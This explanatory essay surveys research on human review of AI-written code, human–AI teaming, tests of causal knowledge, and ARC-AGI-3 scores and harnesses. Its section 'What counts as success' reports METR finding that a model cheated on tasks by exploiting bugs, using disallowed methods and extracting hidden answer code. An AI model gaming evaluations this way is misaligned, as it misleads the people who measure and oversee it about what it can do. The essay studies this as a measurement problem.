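AI systems can produce work faster than people can carefully check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

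The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
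| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the lost human comments would have prevented few serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught those errors instead. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and give little information about how easy the code will be to maintain. Problems with code that nobody fully understands may not appear until someone needs to change it.

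### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, an AI program advised a person, who made the final decision. The paper measures differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

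On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
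| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

When a person and an AI disagree about whether a review is fake, one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the AI is right in 69% of these disagreements. A person who always deferred to the AI would score 73% overall, so checking helps only if the person picks the right side in more than 69% of disagreements. People who are barely better than chance at the task are unlikely to do that. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

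Combinations of people and AI seemed to work better for creating content than for choosing between fixed options (g = 0.19 against −0.27), but only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average.

A reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that explanations were associated with better combined results when people also learned whether their decisions had been correct, and with worse results when they did not. People may need outcome feedback to learn which explanations to trust. However, the reanalysis compares separate studies, and those that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The paper recommends experiments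 that vary the feedback directly.

### When a checker adds causal knowledge

Suppose a model reads the hospital's records and recommends withholding the drug, because only 58% of treated patients recovered, compared with 72% of untreated ones. Different checkers would give it very different information:

| What the checker does | What the model can learn |
|---|---|
| Compares the advice with an answer key based on the same records | Its advice is "correct" |
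| Rejects the advice without giving a reason | Its advice is wrong |
| Asks whether the treated patients were more severely ill | Severity may be a confounder |
| Assigns the drug by coin toss and reports the results | 70% recover with the drug and 60% without it |

The answer key contains the same mistake the model made. The unexplained rejection is more useful, but on a yes-or-no question it provides at most one bit of information. The model could reverse its advice on this drug and make the same error about the next one. The doctor who asks about severity passes on something she already knows about how her colleagues prescribe, and her question helps only if she is right. The trial provides information that neither the model nor the doctor had, and that the records could not have supplied.

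A bare outcome score can carry causal information if it comes from an intervention, as it did for the program that assigned the drug itself. Software tests are also interventions, since the checker chooses the inputs and observes the result. But a failed test does not show which part of the program is responsible. Suppose a pull request makes eight separate changes, and one of them causes a test to fail. If the checker only reports the failure, any of the eight could be the cause. Undoing half of the changes and running the test again narrows the possibilities to four, and two more runs identify the cause. The model could do this itself if it could run the tests.

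Criticism can also prompt a model to run experiments. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' runs, an AI reviewer gave the first draft 3 out of 10 and demanded stronger experiments, and the agent ran them. The agent later compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The agent could not have learned which experiments to run from the score alone.

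A checker's findings during use do not change the model unless developers train on them. If developers train only on the verdicts, the model may learn that this drug works without learning to account for severity. Training on the doctor's question too might teach it to check for confounders in other cases, as explanations helped Lampinen and colleagues' agents learn which features mattered.

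## Tests that separate outcome skill from causal knowledge

When test cases come from the same source as the training cases, a system that relies on a shortcut can score as well as one that relies on the cause. Suppose two programs forecast whether a room will get warmer in the next hour. The room has a heater with an indicator lamp, and in the records the lamp is lit exactly when the heater is on. The room gets warmer in 90% of the hours when the heater is on and in 10% of the others. One program predicts warming whenever the heater is on, and the other whenever the lamp is lit. Only an intervention separates them:

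| Situation | Room gets warmer | Heater program is right | Lamp program is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater and lamp both on | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Heater and lamp both off | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Heater off, someone wires the lamp to stay lit | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Heater on, someone removes the bulb | 90% | 90% | 10% |

If bulbs sometimes fail on their own, ordinary records can separate the programs a little. When the lamp matches the heater in a share m of the hours, the heater program is more accurate by 0.8 × (1 − m). If m is 98%, the gap is 1.6 percentage points and depends on only about 20 hours in every 1,000. A test can distinguish two systems only in cases where their answers differ, so researchers have looked for ways to produce more of these cases.

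### Six test designs

The simplest test is to run a system in changed conditions, such as a building where half of the lamps are broken. Moving the coin in CoinRun did this. Such tests catch only the shortcuts that fail in the new conditions, so a program that listened for the heater's hum would pass in the building with broken lamps. An unseen intervention, such as wiring the lamp to stay lit, checks one causal relationship directly but gives no information about the others.

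Researchers can also test a program on new combinations of familiar actions. The records might include hours with the heater on and hours with the window open, but none with both. A program that had only memorised the result of each situation would have no result for the combination. Madapathi used this design in tests where actions set two variables at once. But failure may be unavoidable. If opening the window triggers a switch that turns the heater off, nobody could learn this from seeing each action separately.

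A researcher can test a language model by changing a rule of a familiar task in words, for example by stating that the device now cools the room. A model that only repeats the usual answer will still predict warming. As with CauSim's questions, passing this test doesn't show that the model could have discovered the rule.

Asking a system new questions about the same environment tests whether it can use its knowledge for more than one purpose. For example, a program trained to forecast how a room warms might have to choose settings that keep the room at 20 degrees overnight. The inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on new labels, is a related method. Researchers can also let a system explore freely, for instance by pressing switches, before giving it a task. This tests discovery most directly, but a system may fail because it explored badly, forgot what it found or planned badly,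 and its score doesn't show which of these happened.

| Test design | What stays the same | What changes | Failure it can expose | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | The task and its mechanisms | How often features occur together | Reliance on a shortcut that has broken | Whether other shortcuts remain |
| Unseen intervention | All mechanisms but one | One variable, set from outside | Mistaking a correlate for a cause | Whether the rest of the causal model is right |
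| New combination of actions | The available actions | Which actions occur together | Memorised results for whole situations | Whether the system could have foreseen an interaction |
| Altered rules | The general method | A stated rule | Recall of the usual answer | Whether the system could discover the rule |
| New questions | The environment | What the system must predict or achieve | Knowledge that serves only one goal | How the system represents what it knows |
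| Free exploration | The environment's hidden rules | The system gathers its own data before the test | Poor experiments or failure to revise beliefs | Which part of the process failed |

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered the rules of 11 tasks, including addition. In base 9, for example, 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62 because one carries at nine instead of ten, but the procedure is otherwise the same. They called the altered versions "counterfactual tasks", although the questions are not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense.

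The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on three of the tasks when it reasoned step by step:

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting what a Python program does | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |

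Half of the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is little better than guessing. To check that GPT-4 understood each new rule, the researchers also asked it much easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. It answered 90% of those correctly, so misunderstanding the instructions explains only a small part of the drop.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%, which suggests that it had not merely memorised sums. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite. They acknowledge that some altered tasks may be inherently harder. For instance, a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key might first recall it in the usual key and then convert it.

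### Changed numbers and irrelevant facts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on a typical new set, possibly because the originals had leaked into their training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

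A harder version of the test added irrelevant facts to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such additions cut one small model's accuracy by more than 65%, and o1-preview, among the strongest models tested, also did significantly worse.

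Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning formally. Their evidence from irrelevant facts is stronger than their evidence from changed numbers. They treated variation in a model's accuracy between problem sets as a sign of fragility, and one model's best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. But a model with a steady 90% chance of solving each problem would typically show a gap of about 13 points across 50 sets of 100 problems by chance alone. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated the benchmark and found that for five models, the effect of changing the problems vanished with every prompt tested. It covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

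Superficial changes affect newer models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems and reports that changes in format and wording have little effect on the stronger models. But performance collapsed on questions that a model should decline to answer, especially those with an impossible premise, such as how many apples remain when someone with five gives away eight.

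Open-ended questions about altered worlds also remain difficult. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six leading models on questions that required tracing the consequences of a change through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable. Because these questions have no single right answer, the scores depend more on how the researchers graded the answers than scores for addition do.

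### Exploring before the test

In all of these studies, the researchers gave the models the rules or expected them to know them. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed a test called WorldTest in which an agent has to find the rules by exploring. It can act for as long as it likes, without rewards, and can restart the environment at any time. When it is ready, it takes a test in a modified environment. Formally, a test is a function

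τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H)

M is the original environment, M′ is the modified one, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps the agent may take. The symbol ξ stands for details not given to the agent in advance, such as which part of the picture will be hidden. While exploring, the agent is told only which type of test is coming.

AutumnBench applies this design to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles. Each world has three tests: choosing which of six images completes a partly hidden scene, spotting when a rule changes, and rearranging part of the grid to match a target. Because the score depends only on what the agent does, people and programs can take the same tests whatever form their knowledge takes.

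Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models from 2025, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better in every world and on every type of test. But the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so a problem counted as solved even if only five people solved it and 15 failed. Each model had one attempt. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference between a model and an average person.

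People also explored differently from the models. Restarting made up about 12.5% of the distinct actions people tried, and waiting to see what would happen made up another 12.5%. The two together made up less than 7% for every model, and Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people were much more likely than models to repeat earlier sequences of actions.

In a world without randomness, restarting lets an agent return to the same starting point and change a single action to see what would have happened otherwise, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Warrier and colleagues did not vary how often anyone restarted, so their results don't show whether restarting caused the higher scores. They also found that models kept applying the rules they had inferred even after detecting that the test contradicted those rules.

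### What an agent must discover in ARC-AGI-3

The turn-based games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, make exploration harder by hiding the goal as well. They are played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. An agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out what each action does, which objects matter and what counts as winning. In one game, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured mechanisms.

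The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so an agent cannot rely on green meaning "go". They require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game has several levels, and later ones require the agent to combine what it learned earlier. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least some people can solve each game.

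For each completed level, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed on a first attempt and a is the number the agent needed. A cap limits the credit for beating people. An uncompleted level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an agent completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as a person, it scores (6/15) × 25% = 10%. Squaring the ratio makes brute-force search unprofitable.

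When the games appeared in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. An agent that completed only the easy first level of each five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%.

### From 0.50% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model can retain. The standard harness lets any company's model carry forward the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses OpenAI's own features to compress long conversations.

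| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported large gains for GPT-5.6 Sol from retaining its reasoning and compressing conversations.

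The same model can therefore fail many levels with one kind of memory and pass nearly all of them with another. A model that scores low on the standard harness may still be able to infer a game's rules but fail to retain them.

Other harnesses can add knowledge of the games themselves. Before release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and tested the harnesses on other games. One raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation took this as evidence that hand-made strategies do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

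### What solving the games implies

ARC Prize concludes that Astra can efficiently build causal world models, and the evidence for this is good, at least for environments like those tested. Nobody told Astra the rules, so it had to learn them through its own interventions. With the provider adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it can't have succeeded mainly by trying everything.

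Lower scores are less informative about causal knowledge. In a 2025 preview competition with only three hidden games, the winner scored 12.58% using a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. Those predictions help with search, but they don't model how the game works.

Astra's notes provide further evidence, since they record which controls rotate or lengthen which mechanisms and list planned sequences of changes. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game that modelled moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. But accurate notes do not prove that a model relies on them. An experimenter could test this by reversing one rule in the notes and checking whether Astra's next moves follow the false rule, much as Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board.

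The games are also much simpler than most real-world causal problems. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals. If a button rotates an object, pressing it again in the same situation will have the same effect. But giving the hospital's drug to one patient reveals almost nothing about whether it works, and differences in how sick patients were can hide its effect in the records. An agent could win every game without being able to design a clinical trial or adjust for a confounder.

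An agent also doesn't need a complete causal model to score well. It might learn how the controls work on the path to the goal and nothing about the rest of the game. Researchers could test for this by asking the agent questions like those in WorldTest after it wins, such as what would happen if two objects swapped places.

### What counts as success

A score also depends on which successes the testers accept. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task it could complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs or using disallowed methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

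Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solving four properly, cheating on four and failing two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the testers leave those tasks out. The tasks are therefore too long for the model under the first rule but within its time horizon under the others. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more:

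| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

Excluding attempts in which the model cheated also left no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

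The choice of rule depends on what the testers want to know. Extracting the hidden code may take causal knowledge of how the evaluation works, but it doesn't show that the model could have written the software. Reading the attempts can reveal whether the model extracted the code or wrote it, just as human code review can reveal faults in programs that pass their tests.

### Training on the test

Suppose the developers of the lamp program add wired lamps and missing bulbs to its training data. The program will soon pass the test it used to fail. It may have learned to use the heater instead, which would be a real improvement. But if all the altered lamps were in one building, it may have learned to trust the lamp everywhere except there. Both versions would pass, so the test would no longer separate them.

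The ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying the moves of people who have solved them, which shows how little a score can mean after such exposure. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) claims that simple strategies, such as repeating one action, are enough for every public game. This is hard to reconcile with the foundation's checks, which require later levels to remain unsolved after a million steps of random play, and with Liew's own random baseline, which scored zero. In any case, the official results come from private games.

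Developers can still train a model for a private test if it closely resembles public examples. In the earlier ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a system saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to infer the rule that turned one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how developers could have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover most kinds of rule in the private test, leaving the model with little to discover.

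The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its colour code. This suggests that the model's training data included ARC tasks, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score. Clarke and colleagues suspected a similar problem with CLadder.

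For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. It also tries to exclude systems that developers have prepared specially for the games, but it cannot inspect everything that went into a commercial model. Developers could still train on large numbers of invented games. A stronger check would be to test a finished model on games with new kinds of rules designed after its training ended.
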